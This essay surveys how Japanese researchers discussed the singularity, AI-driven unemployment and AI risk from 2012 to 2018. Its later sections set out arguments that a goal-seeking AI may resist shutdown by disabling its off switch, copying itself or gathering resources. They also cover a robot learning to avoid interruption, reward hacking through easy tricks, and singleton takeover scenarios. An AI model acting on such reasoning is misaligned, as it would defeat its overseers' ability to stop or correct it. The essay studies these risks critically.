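Matsuda was interested in the singularity because he worried about resources. In July 2012 he wrote in *技術的特異点* (Matsuda, 2012) ("The Technological Singularity"), a two-page article, that the Earth could not support China and India at Japanese or American living standards. He presented Kurzweil's forecast as the ultra-optimistic alternative. His 2014 paper for JSAI's convention went further, arguing that either industrial civilisation would collapse by the end of the century and people would return to a stone age, or they would turn into something beyond human. He dismissed a sustainable society running on renewable energy as a dream, since in his view no dynamic system stays still. His worry about resources explains his interest in the singularity, but it is not evidence that the singularity will happen.

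He took his dates from Kurzweil, including 2029 for the first computer to pass the Turing test and become conscious, though he told readers not to take that year too strictly. Until then he expected people to team up with narrow AI, for example through a virtual secretary or smart glasses that display information.

Matsuda thought the effect people would feel most keenly would be technological unemployment, Keynes's term for the loss of jobs to machines. He counted two earlier waves, during the industrial revolution and with the factory robots of the 1980s, and accepted that many new jobs had appeared both times. He thought the third wave would be different because it would reach ordinary office workers and come too fast for people to learn the new jobs. He also considered an optimistic outcome, in which machines produce everything cheaply and nobody has to work, but he expected a few people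 to keep the extra wealth under capitalism as it stood.

The point about speed is his best one. It depends on how quickly employers adopt new machines, not on the singularity or on how quickly computers improve.

The meaning of "2045 problem" shifted as the term spread. Hatano (2016), in *SINGULARITYと法* ("The Singularity and Law"), uses it for the theory that AI will become conscious and escape human control, and names Kurzweil as a supporter. But according to Matsuda, Kurzweil expected people to merge with AI rather than fight it.

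### Kurzweil's arithmetic

In January 2015 the magazine of the Information Processing Society of Japan (IPSJ) ran a New Year feature by fourteen authors, "Future of Human and ICT: Only 30 Years until the Singularity?" In his introduction, *編集にあたって* (Tsukamoto, 2015) ("From the Editor"), Masahiko Tsukamoto of Kobe University complained that Japan spent almost nothing on the subject and that the government's long-term science strategy left it out.

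Tsukamoto quoted the calculation behind Kurzweil's date. By the mid-2040s, 1,000 dollars will buy 10²⁶ calculations per second. The intelligence created in one year, at a total cost of about 10¹² dollars, will then be about a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence today. The steps are:

- Thousand-dollar machines bought in a year: 10¹² ÷ 10³ = 10⁹
- Their combined speed: 10⁹ × 10²⁶ = 10³⁵ calculations per second
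- All human brains together, if the ratio is a billion: 10³⁵ ÷ 10⁹ = 10²⁶
- One brain, if there are ten billion people: 10²⁶ ÷ 10¹⁰ = 10¹⁶

On this forecast, a single thousand-dollar machine would match the computing power of everyone alive. The population figure hardly matters, since using the 7.3 billion people of 2015 only raises the ratio from 1 billion to about 1.4 billion. The figure for the brain is much less certain. If a brain does 10¹⁹ calculations per second, the ratio falls to a million. Even this would only move the forecast from 2045 to 2055 if computing power per dollar doubles every year, because it then grows about a thousandfold in ten years.

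The result is far more sensitive to the rate of growth. Matsuda's 2012 article gives one to two years as the doubling time in Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip grows exponentially. Its chart of computing power per thousand dollars ends in 2000, and the scale stops at 10¹⁰ calculations per second. A generous assumption is that computers had reached the top of that scale by 2000. If computing power then doubled every year, 1,000 dollars would buy about 3.5 × 10²³ calculations per second in 2045, the equivalent of 35 million brains. If it doubled every two years, 1,000 dollars would buy about 6 × 10¹⁶, or six brains. Reaching 10²⁶ would take 53 doublings in 45 years, or one every ten months, which is faster than either rate.

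Even if the hardware arrives on time, a fast computer still needs a program to be intelligent, and Arakawa and colleagues noted that Kurzweil gave no recipe for one. Adding up brains is also a strange way to measure intelligence. Ten billion people can do a lot of work in parallel, but they are not ten billion times as clever as one person, and most of them together could not prove a theorem that one good mathematician can. Matsuda's 2012 article gives Kurzweil's ratio as a trillion or more, a thousand times the figure in the IPSJ feature, but the rest of the article would be the same if he had written a billion.

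Tsukamoto thought that once computers were cleverer than people, they would inevitably improve science and technology and, within a few years, solve problems that had seemed hopeless. This is plausible for mathematics, but in fields that need experiments, even a cleverer researcher has to wait for the results.

### Other views in the IPSJ feature

Hideyuki Tokuda of Keio University had interviewed Kurzweil for Japanese television, and afterwards Kurzweil wrote "Accelerating" on a card for him. In *シンギュラリティをめぐる論点* (Tokuda, 2015) ("Points at Issue about the Singularity"), Tokuda accepted that technology might advance exponentially but, unlike Kurzweil, doubted that laws and institutions would keep up. Japanese traffic law, for example, provided for "vehicles", so a robot on a public road had to have brake lights and indicators. After the 2011 earthquake, organisations had helped rescuers by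 putting personal data on maps in ways that the privacy law did not allow, and more than three years later nobody had changed the law to permit this in emergencies.

Tokuda's objection concerns when technology affects people's lives, so it matters more for forecasts about work than for those about the machines themselves. The objection is weaker for software than for robots, because office software can be introduced without a traffic law.

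In *シンギュラリティのもたらすビジネスインパクト* (Hiroguchi, 2015) ("The Business Impact of the Singularity"), Masayuki Hiroguchi of the office equipment company Ricoh Japan argued that the singularity was beyond debate because America and Europe were racing towards it. But the history of AI shows that people can pursue a goal for decades without reaching it. Hiroguchi expected less need for engineers, designers, doctors and teachers. In his view, a superintelligence would have no program in the usual sense, so it would need no programmers, though it might need somebody to teach it. He wrote that the singularity would be humanity's last revolution and that a country that lost the race would never get a second chance. He urged companies to develop the core technology, supply parts and services around it, or apply it.

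In the dissenting essay, *Singularity: Nothing Changes* (Gunji, 2015), Yukio-Pegio Gunji of Waseda University argued that a machine can overtake people only where they can be compared on a single scale. He gave the example of two people who eat the same grilled saury, a common autumn fish. They taste it differently, and neither experience is better. If a computer could taste the fish as he does, he would not conclude that he no longer needed to eat it.

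Gunji supported this with an argument about how the brain makes judgements. On a standard account, the brain starts with a hypothesis and revises it as data come in. Gunji compared this to a climber in fog who always walks uphill. The method works on a mountain with one peak, but when stimuli keep arriving and have to be compared, there are many peaks and the climber may get stuck on a low one. To escape, the brain has to change how it describes the data, and nothing determines which new description it must use. A programmer can choose one and build it, but the result is one model among many, not a copy of anybody's judgement. He concluded that people would never live on inside a computer.

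Gunji's argument is somewhat persuasive against uploading minds. It is much less reassuring about work, because employers do measure people on a single scale, roughly what they produce against what they cost, and a machine can grill the fish without tasting it. Gunji himself expected intelligent machines to intrude on human society, and thought people would cope, as living things always have with intrusions from outside.

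### The Tokyo summit of September 2015

The magazine *WIRED* held the debate's best-attended event at Toranomon Hills in Tokyo on 29 September 2015, the day before SIG-AGI's founding symposium. More than 600 people came, according to Dentsu-ho's *WIRED Hosts "Singularity Summit" to Explore AI and Humanity's Future* (2015). The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) officially supported the event.

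Matsuda repeated his dates there. He put research investment in the United States, Europe and Japan in the ratio 100 to 10 to 1, and said that Japan's defeat was certain if this continued. He warned that countries that missed the singularity would sink to the level of developing nations. In his 2014 paper he had given another reason for wanting a Japanese AI, arguing that an AI would get its values from whoever raised it and that Japan might therefore need one with a "Yamato spirit", a traditional phrase for the Japanese character.

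He hoped the software would come from the whole brain architecture group and the hardware from Motoaki Saito of the chip company PEZY Computing. Saito was planning an exascale supercomputer, which would do 10¹⁸ calculations per second, about a hundred times as many as Japan's K computer. He also presented a plan to fit circuits equivalent to 7.3 billion human brains into six litres.

These two figures are hard to reconcile. At 10¹⁶ calculations per second for each brain, an exascale machine matches a hundred brains. To match 7.3 billion, the six-litre machine would have to be 73 million times as fast, unless "equivalent" meant something else, such as the number of components. In that case, the claim was about how densely engineers could pack circuits, and is weak evidence of what the machine could do.

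The best-known line of the day was an appeal to "trigger the Singularity from Japan". The English version of Dentsu-ho's report attributes it to Saito, but the speaker then says that Mr Saito will build the hardware and young people should write the software. The line seems more likely to be Matsuda's, since the passage describes his talk.

Ben Goertzel gave the audience a median expert forecast of 2040 for AGI and 2060 for superintelligence. Dentsu-ho's reporter concluded that experts now agreed it would come and were only discussing when. A median is poor evidence of that agreement because it does not show how widely the answers are spread.

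### Inoue's argument that general AI would end paid work

The most developed economic forecast came from Tomohiro Inoue, a macroeconomist at Komazawa University who had studied computer science and worked for an IT company. In February 2015 he and Koichi Takahashi of RIKEN started a study group on AI and society. He also wrote an article with Yamakawa and Ichise for the journal of Japan's electronics engineers, with a title to the effect that AGI will set off the singularity.

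Economists usually answer fears of mass unemployment by arguing that when a machine takes over a task, goods become cheaper, people spend the savings on other things, and workers move to jobs that machines cannot do. Inoue accepted this argument for narrow AI, since a program that reads X-rays cannot also do a laid-off employee's new job. But general AI could learn the new job too, leaving workers with no jobs to move to. Inoue (2025) writes in the magazine *Ad Studies* that AI becomes more like a person as it advances, while a steam engine never comes to behave like one, however much it improves.

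In *The Second Great Divergence* (Inoue, 2016), a paper for JSAI's convention, he worked out what this would do to growth. Economists often describe production with a formula of this kind:

Y = A × K^(1/3) × L^(2/3)

Y is output, A is the level of technology, K is capital such as machines, and L is labour. The exponents are typical values. If a country doubles its machines but not its workers, output rises by only 26 per cent, because there are not enough people to operate the extra machines. Each further machine adds less than the last, so a rich country grows only as fast as its technology improves. Inoue thought this was why Japan and America grew at one or two per cent a year.

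If general AI replaces labour completely, L disappears and the formula becomes:

Y = A × K

Doubling the machines now doubles output. If people invest a share s of output and a share d of the machines wears out each year, output grows at a rate of roughly s × A − d, plus the growth rate of A. The growth rate therefore keeps rising as technology improves. In an invented example, A starts at 0.3 and grows by 1 per cent a year, s is 20 per cent and d is 4 per cent. The economy grows by 3 per cent a year at first, and by 9 per cent a year after seventy years, when A has doubled.

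Inoue predicted that countries that adopted general AI early would pull away from the others, much as Britain and other Western countries pulled away from Asia and Africa in the nineteenth century. Inoue's title refers to that earlier split, which historians call the great divergence.

The same model led Inoue to propose basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. If production needs no labour, the share of income that goes to owners of capital approaches 100 per cent, leaving almost nothing for wages. A longer version of the paper therefore proposed basic income for people who own no capital (Inoue, 2017). His 2016 book *人工知能と経済の未来* ("AI and the Future of the Economy") added that machines may produce more than people without wages can afford to buy, which could cause a deflationary slump during a technological boom.

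Inoue's date for general AI had less support than his economics. His 2016 paper cites WBAI's outlook that the research would have a clear path to AGI by 2030, then considers what would follow if general AI appeared around that year. By August, the business site Biz/Zine was introducing a talk by Inoue and Takahashi by saying that people expected general AI to be complete around 2030. In a few months, WBAI's hope for a clear path had become a forecast of completed general AI. The forecast was also not independent of WBAI, since Takahashi was its deputy chair.

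### Replies to Inoue

Many economists replied that earlier technological unemployment had been local and temporary, and that unemployment caused by AI would be too. This assumes that people will always do some work better or more cheaply than machines, which Inoue denied. The disagreement cannot be settled from past cases, because none involved a machine that could learn every job.

General ability does not imply complete replacement, because a machine may be able to do a job and still cost more than a person. Yano and Furukawa (2020), in *Economic Black Holes and Labor Singularities*, modelled an economy in which AI copies itself, and found that the outcome depended on whether production was obstructed. Without obstruction, all workers move into the industry that suits human labour best, but if congestion severely limits production, they all lose their jobs within a finite time. So even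 self-replicating AI need not end employment, though the model does not guarantee good wages for those who still have work.

Another difficulty is that Inoue's formula for the AI economy leaves out the land, energy and materials that machines need. His own history describes farming economies as stuck because people could not make more land. If land, energy or materials run short in the AI economy, doubling the machines no longer doubles output, and growth slows again. Matsuda, who began from the exhaustion of resources, could have raised this objection, but he thought the singularity would solve that problem.

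Other forecasters expected large but limited job losses. In April 2016 METI estimated that Japan would have 7.35 million fewer jobs by 2030 if it did nothing, and 1.61 million fewer if it reformed regulation and education and companies worked together. The ministry also feared that foreign firms would use their AI to take over the core of Japanese businesses and reduce them to subcontractors. That would make a basic income harder to fund, because a government can't easily tax profits that go abroad.

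Noriko Arai of the National Institute of Informatics ran a project to test whether a program could pass the University of Tokyo's entrance examination. In *人工知能の近未来* ("The Near Future of AI"; NIRA, 2015), a set of interviews from a Tokyo think tank, she reported that the program already scored about average in mock examinations and, with well-chosen subjects, had an 80 per cent chance of getting into 80 per cent of private universities. She thought machines might replace only about 30 per cent of white-collar jobs, because deep learning was a kind of statistics and would never understand meaning. Whether or not she was right about meaning, her argument did not predict later examination results. In 2025 an AI system reportedly scored above the lowest passing mark for the University of Tokyo's most competitive course.

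The data supported neither side. In September 2018 Inoue told a research group at the transport ministry that no statistics yet showed AI raising Japan's productivity or growth. This was consistent with his theory, which expected the great change only from general AI, but did not confirm it.

### Matsuo on timing and on Japan's chances

Yutaka Matsuo made more specific forecasts than the others. In his March 2015 slides, *人工知能の未来* ("The Future of AI") (Matsuo, 2015), he expected deep learning to develop in six stages up to about 2030. It would begin with images, then combine several senses, learn the results of its own actions, form concepts from acting, attach words to those concepts, and finally gain knowledge by reading. Each stage would make new products possible, from medical image diagnosis through self-driving cars to translation and support for office workers. He put language near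 the end, as Ichisugi had in his roadmap.

His forecasts about work followed from these stages. He expected AI to spread fairly quickly in law, medicine and accounting within five years. In five to fifteen years, employers would hardly need guards or others whose job is to watch, because a system that has learned what is normal is well suited to noticing what is odd. People would still do creative work and handle unusual customer requests during that period. After fifteen years, work would split between jobs that need broad judgement, such as management, and jobs where customers want to deal with a person, such as sales or massage.

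Matsuo explained the singularity with two calculations. If each AI system builds a successor 0.9 times as good, quality after a thousand generations is 0.9¹⁰⁰⁰, or practically zero. If each successor is 1.1 times as good, it is 1.1¹⁰⁰⁰, or practically infinite. A small difference in ability therefore leads to opposite results, as long as the ratio stays the same. If improvements get harder and each gain is half the last (10 per cent, then 5, then 2.5), the system never gets more than about 21 per cent better than it was at the start. Nobody knew which pattern AI would follow. By the time of his NIRA interview in May or June, Matsuo said he found it hard to imagine AI creating AI at all.

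He was more hopeful than Matsuda about Japan. He told NIRA that Japan's AI society had about 3,000 members, compared with about 5,000 in the international one, and that Japanese speakers were at no disadvantage in working with algorithms. He said Japan could catch up in about two years if it trained a new generation of engineers in deep learning, and that an ageing country needed the technology more than one with plenty of workers.

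Comparing the number of members understated the gap with foreign companies, which could also spend heavily on computers. Matsuo's slides listed Google's purchase of DeepMind for about 42 billion yen and the Chinese company Baidu's research budget of 30 billion yen. In the same set of interviews, Masakazu Kobayashi of KDDI's research institute said that Japanese universities and companies had missed the start of deep learning in 2006, and that new institutes could waste public money if individual researchers lacked judgement.

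### The forecasts in 2026

Inoue still makes the same argument but now defines general AI more narrowly. In *2050年の未来社会における仕事の在り方* (Inoue, undated) ("How People Will Work in the Society of 2050"), slides that cite a report from 2026, he defines it as AI that can do most of what an average worker does on a computer. This would be much easier to achieve by 2030, but it weakens the link to his economics, because the formula without labour requires machines to replace cooks, builders and nurses too. He quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who expects general AI within a few years and thinks half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear within five years.

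Surveyed experts give much later dates. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute reports a median of 2050 for AGI among its experts, assuming that it arrives before 2100. That is ten years later than the median Goertzel quoted in 2015, though the surveys are not strictly comparable. The institute also defines AGI more strictly than Inoue does, requiring the AI to beat a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. In another 2026 publication, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...*, the institute notes that its median expert seems to be substantially underestimating progress, so AGI may arrive earlier.

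Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026) find in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI is 19 per cent below that of their peers. This fits Matsuda's fear that the third wave would reach office workers, but it falls far short of the end of paid work that Inoue predicted.

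## What the researchers said about danger, 2013 to 2017

When people in Japan talked about the risks of AI in these years, they mostly meant lost jobs. The researchers who wanted to build AGI also wrote about accidents, misuse and machines that nobody could stop, usually briefly, in a two-page conference paper, a few lecture slides or a magazine interview. They disagreed about whether a machine would ever have a reason to resist its owners.

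### Ichisugi's case for regulation

In his paper for JSAI's convention of May 2014, Ichisugi mainly argued that AGI was feasible, but in the second half he considered how an artificial brain would differ from a natural one. He expected it to solve problems about as well as a person does, and to have free will and self-awareness to the extent that people do. The two differences he saw were that an artificial brain would be free of biological limits and that engineers would develop it to be useful, whereas natural brains evolved to help animals leave offspring.

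Without biological limits, its speed and memory would depend only on what the owner could pay. Ichisugi was more worried that it would have no lifespan and could easily modify and copy itself, which he called causes of serious danger. He did not describe how the harm would come about, but a dangerous program, unlike a dangerous person, can run on a thousand computers for as long as somebody supplies the power. A program that has modified itself may also have lost the properties its makers tested. Speed probably deserved more of his attention too, since an ordinary mind running a thousand times faster than a person's would do a year's thinking in under nine hours.

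Ichisugi drew part of a remedy from the other difference. Animals have emotions and desires because these helped their ancestors reproduce, so engineers don't need to copy them. They can design the machine's rewards so that it feels pleasure when it does its job well. However, a robot that doesn't mind falling over will soon break, so its designers have to make physical shocks unpleasant for it. Ichisugi saw that this could lead to a desire for self-preservation. He thought engineers would be the ones adding this desire and could control its strength, and he wanted them to make it no stronger than necessary and to put service to people first.

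Ichisugi's proposals for regulation started from "inherent safety", a principle in machinery design. The designer makes the hazard itself small, for example by limiting a machine's kinetic energy, instead of relying only on guards and alarms. A robot arm with a weak motor can't break anybody's bones, even if its software fails. Ichisugi applied the same principle to intelligence, proposing that robots on the market have only the physical, learning and reasoning abilities they need. He also distinguished accidents, such as a robot breaking down or running out of control, from deliberate misuse. To reduce both, he wanted to regulate the development, manufacture and possession of highly intelligent robots, treating them as potentially hazardous objects and weapons.

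The minimum is easy to define for a robot with one job. A dishwashing robot, for example, doesn't need to know chemistry. The minimum is much harder to define for AGI, which is meant to handle tasks that nobody planned for. Applied strictly, the rule would keep AGI off the open market. Ichisugi may have intended this, with only licensed owners getting the most capable machines. Enforcement is a more serious problem, because the police can't find and count copies of a program as easily as guns, and Ichisugi had named easy copying as one of the dangers. His rules would therefore work best where the danger depends on a robot's body.

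Ichisugi cited five sources. The only one on safety was a 2013 article on inherent safety by the Japanese engineer Masao Mukaidono, and the other four were about the brain and machine learning.

### What Yamakawa learned in Oxford

Yamakawa had more contact with English-speaking researchers. Nick Bostrom spoke at AGI-12, which Yamakawa attended in 2012. Yamakawa reported on it for JSAI's magazine, along with AGI Impacts, a conference about the effects of AGI. So many of the papers submitted to AGI Impacts were about risk that the editors dropped "impacts" from the title of the resulting volume. In his December 2013 slides, Yamakawa listed MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute and noted that much of the field was studying risk.

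Yamakawa's August 2015 interview with Dentsu-ho shows that he knew the arguments about danger. He described a point made by the American researcher Steve Omohundro ("Omandoro" in the magazine's automatic English translation) and said he considered it crucial. People are used to treating AI as a tool, so they give it a goal directly, such as winning at chess. But a program can't get better at chess while its power is off, so it may adopt the further goal of staying in existence, for example by copying itself over the internet, or of getting more computing resources. As means become ends in this way, hostility towards people could become one of its goals. Omohundro also used a chess program in his paper for the AGI Impacts volume, so Yamakawa may well have first come across the example through that conference.

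Yamakawa also cited Bostrom on the need to design an AI's values and to contain it properly. He agreed that people should work out how to control AI before it surpasses them, and thought this would greatly reduce the risk. He was less convinced by Hugo de Garis, who predicted a huge war between people who want to make way for superintelligence and people who put human survival first. He thought it unrealistic to assume that a superintelligence would inevitably destroy humanity, but said the possible damage was too great to ignore the idea completely.

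Yamakawa proposed giving every advanced AI two top-level goals, the happiness of all and the survival of humanity. He thought these could conflict. People might be happier if they were all alike and lived in harmony, since acting differently from the group isn't always easy, but a lack of diversity would make humanity easier to wipe out. He hoped AI would help decide the balance.

This proposal concerns value alignment, although he did not use the term. But Omohundro's argument applies to these goals too. An AI that has to secure everyone's happiness can't do so while switched off, and it has far more reason to gather resources than a chess program does. It would also need to know what happiness is. Yamakawa himself reported that an ethics expert had told an international conference that human ethics contains contradictions, which makes it hard to put into logical form.

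He described another danger that could arise without machines rebelling, which was that people would delegate too many decisions to them. People already let machines make the final decision in high-speed share trading, and they pick books and restaurants from the top of a ranking. He thought people would always be tempted to delegate more because it is efficient. He had little objection when this affected only the people who chose to delegate, but he wanted society to agree before anyone handed over company management, court rulings or driving. If a self-driving car caused an accident, its AI could explain what had happened, and could even pay compensation if the law let it own property. But he thought victims would get little satisfaction from seeing the AI deleted, because only living people can show responsibility by being open to punishment.

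Supporters of brain-like AI could argue that people would find it easier to understand and trust than other kinds. Ichisugi expected an artificial brain to behave much like a natural one, so it might easily use tools made for people and learn from human teaching materials. Its mistakes would presumably be ones a teacher could recognise. The main objection is that people trust one another largely because they share feelings and needs, which Ichisugi wanted engineers to redesign. A machine with humanlike memory and vision could still have goals that no person has ever had. Yamakawa expected the first human-level AGI to resemble the brain if his project succeeded, but he thought the resemblance might disappear once AI systems began designing their successors.

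### Openness and the concentration of power

Both Yamakawa and Matsuo worried about who would own AGI. Yamakawa thought that AI would speed up technological development and widen the gap between countries that had it and countries that didn't. In his slides of March 2015, Matsuo asked whether a private organisation, such as an American IT company, might monopolise the technology, and what would happen if one country ran its own project. He suggested that Japan, as a peaceful nation, should hold open discussions and share its technology with the world, but he also said that Japan should aim to be the first country to pass the singularity.

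WBAI sought to address concentration by publishing its technology for everyone. Yamakawa said in the interview that WBAI would promote the long-term development of AGI in the public interest and take safety into account. It would also disclose technical information so that specialists in ethics, economics and other fields could join the discussion. This is sensible, because outsiders can't judge the risks of a system they know nothing about.

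However, openness makes misuse easier. In the same interview, Yamakawa warned that people might misuse AI and compared it with nuclear technology and biotechnology, where few would want every result to be freely available. The plan also fits badly with Ichisugi's proposals. If a highly intelligent robot is potentially a weapon that nobody should possess without permission, its designs should probably not be free to download. In 2015 this caused no practical conflict, because modules that imitated parts of the brain were harmless and an open group could publish its early work and stop later. Yamakawa said WBAI would disclose information "appropriately", which would allow it to stop publishing, but he did not say what would justify doing so.

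### Matsuo and the drive to survive

Matsuo also asked in his slides whether AI would conquer humanity, and answered "No". He argued that a machine would need life as well as intelligence to do this, and he considered two ways of combining them. Researchers could start with artificial life and make it intelligent, but he said research on artificial life was very hard and had made almost no progress. Or they could start with AI and make it alive, which would mean programming how it preserved itself, both physically and in software, how it reproduced and how it improved itself. They would also have to build in instincts, and desires suited to each stage of its development. Living things acquired all this through a very long process of selection, and Matsuo thought a program designed to include it would not work at all.

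He also called AI a "subsystem" of human society in the interviews that the Tokyo think tank NIRA published in August 2015. He argued that people set a purpose and AI finds a good way to achieve it, so people will use AI and never be used by it.

Matsuo's argument works against film robots, which tend to want power for the same reasons people do. It doesn't answer Omohundro, whose example involves no programmed instinct. Suppose a program wins 80 per cent of its games if people leave it running, but there is a 10 per cent chance that somebody will switch it off before the game ends. Its chance of winning is then 0.9 × 0.8, or 72 per cent. If it can disable the switch without playing any worse, that chance rises to 80 per cent, so a program that always picks the option most likely to lead to a win will disable the switch. The same reasoning applies to almost any goal that the program has to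 be running to achieve. Omohundro had made the general argument in 2008 and Bostrom in 2012. Greater intelligence doesn't remove the problem, because getting better at pursuing a goal doesn't make a program take its owner's other wishes into account.

Omohundro's argument begins with what Matsuo described as a tool, a system that finds a good way to achieve whatever purpose people give it. The argument applies only if the program can take its off switch into account and do something about it. A chess program that searches only moves on the board can do neither, so Matsuo was right about the systems of 2015. But he also forecast that within a few years AI would learn the consequences of its actions and make plans, and a program would need these abilities to work out what happens when somebody switches it off.

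Matsuo may have known this reply, since he had plenty of opportunity to hear it. He organised the study group with Yamakawa, and he had become JSAI's chief editor in 2012 and still held the post when its magazine published Yamakawa's report from Oxford. But his slides don't mention or answer the reply.

Other NIRA interviewees had different views. Masahiko Tsukamoto, who wore a computer every day and encouraged others to do the same, thought an AI might somehow become malicious. He proposed letting AI develop through wearable devices controlled by their users' brains, so that people would become cleverer along with it. He did not explain how the malice would arise, and people who depend on a device for information may not be in control of it. Osamu Sakura, who studied science and society at the University of Tokyo, saw no reason to assume hostility, since cars and aircraft had surpassed people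 long ago without becoming enemies. He was more worried that a trivial slip could cause a major accident. His concern is closer to the English-language argument than Tsukamoto's is, because leaving something out of a goal is also a slip.

### The ethics committee's article of 2016

Matsuo had certainly come across Bostrom by September 2016. *Artificial Intelligence and Ethics* (Matsuo, Nishida and colleagues, 2016) presented views that JSAI's ethics committee had broadly agreed on. Its nine authors, who included a science fiction novelist and a science writer, discussed Kurzweil, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and a book by the television producer James Barrat, who thought AI could bring about the end of humanity. They wrote that a common theme of these books was fear of an intelligence that modifies itself and develops beyond human control.

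Most of the AI experts on the committee rejected this fear. Nobody had found a workable way to build an AI that rewrites itself into something better, at least with the technology of 2016. The article cited support from abroad, where both the fear and the best-known replies to it had originated. Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, two leaders of deep learning, had said at a 2015 workshop that people were confusing intelligence with traits that humans owe to evolution, such as the desire to survive and to dominate others. Matsuo made essentially the same argument. Andrew Ng, then head of research at Baidu, compared the worry to fearing overpopulation on Mars.

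But Matsuo and colleagues also accepted that nobody could prove the risk was zero and that experts had misjudged technology before. They were sceptical of a paper by Federico Pistono on how people might deliberately or accidentally create an evil AI, which they suspected of playing to the crowd. They took a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and others, mostly at Google, much more seriously. It sorted accidents by cause:

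- The designer chooses the wrong goal. A robot told only to carry boxes quickly may knock over a vase on the way, or it may find an easy trick that earns its reward without doing the work.
- The designer knows the right goal, but checking each result is expensive, so the system has to guess from a few examples.
- The goal is fine, but the system has too little data or a poor model. It may try something harmful while exploring, or make bad decisions in situations that its training did not cover.

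In a footnote, they compared the harmful side effects in the first category to Bostrom's story of a machine that makes as many paper clips as possible, even out of people. The comparison captures only part of the story, since Bostrom's machine is frightening mainly because it is too capable for people to stop.

The committee also discussed research by Laurent Orseau at Google DeepMind, which newspapers had reported as an "emergency stop button" for AI. For example, a warehouse robot might earn a reward for each box it carries, while a person sometimes stops it for safety. Each stop reduces its reward, so it may learn to avoid that person or the part of the warehouse where the stops happen. Orseau looked for training methods that would not teach an agent to avoid interruption. Matsuo and colleagues wrote that even experts could accept that such dangers were possible.

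They did not mention that this conflicts with what LeCun and Bengio had said. If a robot can learn to avoid being stopped because stopping reduces its reward, it doesn't need evolution or a programmer to give it a desire to survive. The committee had therefore accepted a simple version of Omohundro's argument as an engineering problem, while most of its experts still rejected the idea that AI itself was a risk. They may have thought that the warehouse robot would be easy to fix and that superintelligence could not be built.

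The authors considered the people who use AI a more immediate danger. In July 2016, police in Dallas had killed a barricaded suspect with a bomb carried by a remote-controlled robot. The authors also warned that people become attached to anything they can converse with, so a conversational agent could get them to buy things, commit crimes or fall in love. Japanese television had shown a Chinese man in love with the chatbot Xiaoice. The committee left open whether a company should be allowed to present a product in a certain way if it knows that doing so will certainly make a particular customer buy it.

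### Preparing before a crisis

Arisa Ema, a University of Tokyo researcher who also co-wrote the 2016 article, had already described the English-speaking field in the AGI session at JSAI's 2015 convention. Her *Artificial Intelligence and Future Society* introduced five British and American organisations: the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, a centre for existential risk in Cambridge, the Future of Life Institute in Boston, Stanford's hundred-year study of AI, and MIRI. She gave Bostrom's definition of existential risk, roughly anything that could wipe out humanity or destroy the potential of intelligent life from Earth. She also explained that in 2014 MIRI had decided to leave public warnings to the other institutions and concentrate on the technical problem of Friendly AI.

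Ema noticed that the same people were involved in several of the five organisations. Bostrom directed the Oxford institute and had a role at three of the other four. Jaan Tallinn, who had made his money from Skype, donated to the Cambridge centre and helped found the Boston organisation. MIRI published a book by Stuart Armstrong, who worked for Bostrom. Ema presented the organisations as a loose network with a sensible division of labour. The overlap is also a reason for caution, because five organisations that share advisers and donors do not provide five independent opinions.

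Ema thought Japan had made a start with JSAI's ethics committee and a few study groups, but still lacked money, shared concepts, researchers from enough disciplines, and links between those researchers. She also argued that researchers can be responsible for harm they did not foresee if they should have tried to find out about it. Since about 2000, scientists in biotechnology and nanotechnology had discussed the effects of their work with outsiders from an early stage. She thought AI researchers would soon be unable to excuse themselves by saying their technology was still under development.

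It is hard to say how far ahead a researcher must look. Nobody could fulfil a duty to anticipate everything that might go wrong with AGI. Ema did not set a limit, but she also did not want to hold back the field's pioneering spirit. Following Koichi Hori, another University of Tokyo researcher, she suggested that people discuss what kind of society they want instead of vaguely guessing what will happen. But that discussion can't replace a forecast, because the technology may make what people want impossible.

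The ethics committee held its third meeting as a public discussion at the same convention, according to the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence's *第3回 人工知能学会 倫理委員会* ("Third Meeting of the JSAI Ethics Committee"). It held another public discussion the following year.

Sakurai, Ema and Inoue opened SIG-AGI's first meeting with papers on society, whose abstracts do not mention a machine that resists control. Sakurai wanted AGI researchers and social scientists to redesign society together. Ema's preparations for a crisis included talking to the public about risk in advance. Doing so takes little effort, and people are more likely to believe a researcher who warned them early than one who starts explaining after an accident.

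By contrast, the volunteers behind the blockchain proposal of September 2017 wanted to support whatever research would produce AGI soonest. In the abstract of *To support the general artificial intelligence researcher*, Iwami, Kadooka and colleagues (2017) promise a fourth industrial revolution without mentioning danger. In his 2014 paper, Ichisugi was also enthusiastic about AGI, which he thought could make humanity limitlessly rich, but he still wanted rules on who could own it.

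### Takahashi's four futures

Koichi Takahashi, WBAI's deputy chair, produced a more systematic account of the danger, but slightly too late for this period. He first presented it at JSAI's convention in June 2018, as Takahashi (2018), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*. His English translation of 2023 describes four possible futures:

- In the singleton scenario, one AI improves itself until no opponent has an effective answer to it.
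- In the multipolar scenario, a singleton is technically possible, but treaties or rivalry prevent it, at least for a while.
- In the ecosystem scenario, AI systems reach their limits before any of them can dominate, and many of them come to depend on one another.
- In the upper-bound scenario, machines designed by people never become able to act without human instructions.

Takahashi took the first two from Bostrom. The third, for which he cited a 2017 work by Yamakawa, offers a different reply to Matsuo. People would be unable to shut down an ecosystem of AI systems because too much of their lives would depend on it, as with the internet or the power grid today. This would be true even if none of the machines had a drive to survive. Takahashi also thought that such an ecosystem could become unpredictable if the individual systems or the links between them were complicated enough.

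He then looked for physical limits on how far one machine could get ahead. Erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy:

E = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature, this comes to about 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Takahashi estimated that an arithmetic operation on a conventional computer must lose about 10⁻¹⁸ joules. On his figures, a brain does 10¹⁶ calculations a second on 10 watts, or 10⁻¹⁵ joules per calculation. A conventional computer could therefore become at most about a thousand times as efficient as a brain. (For the ten-bit numbers he assumed, his formula gives about 10⁻¹⁹ joules, which would raise the limit to ten thousand.) A machine far beyond human performance would therefore need a lot of energy, unless its engineers used quantum computing or other methods that don't lose information.

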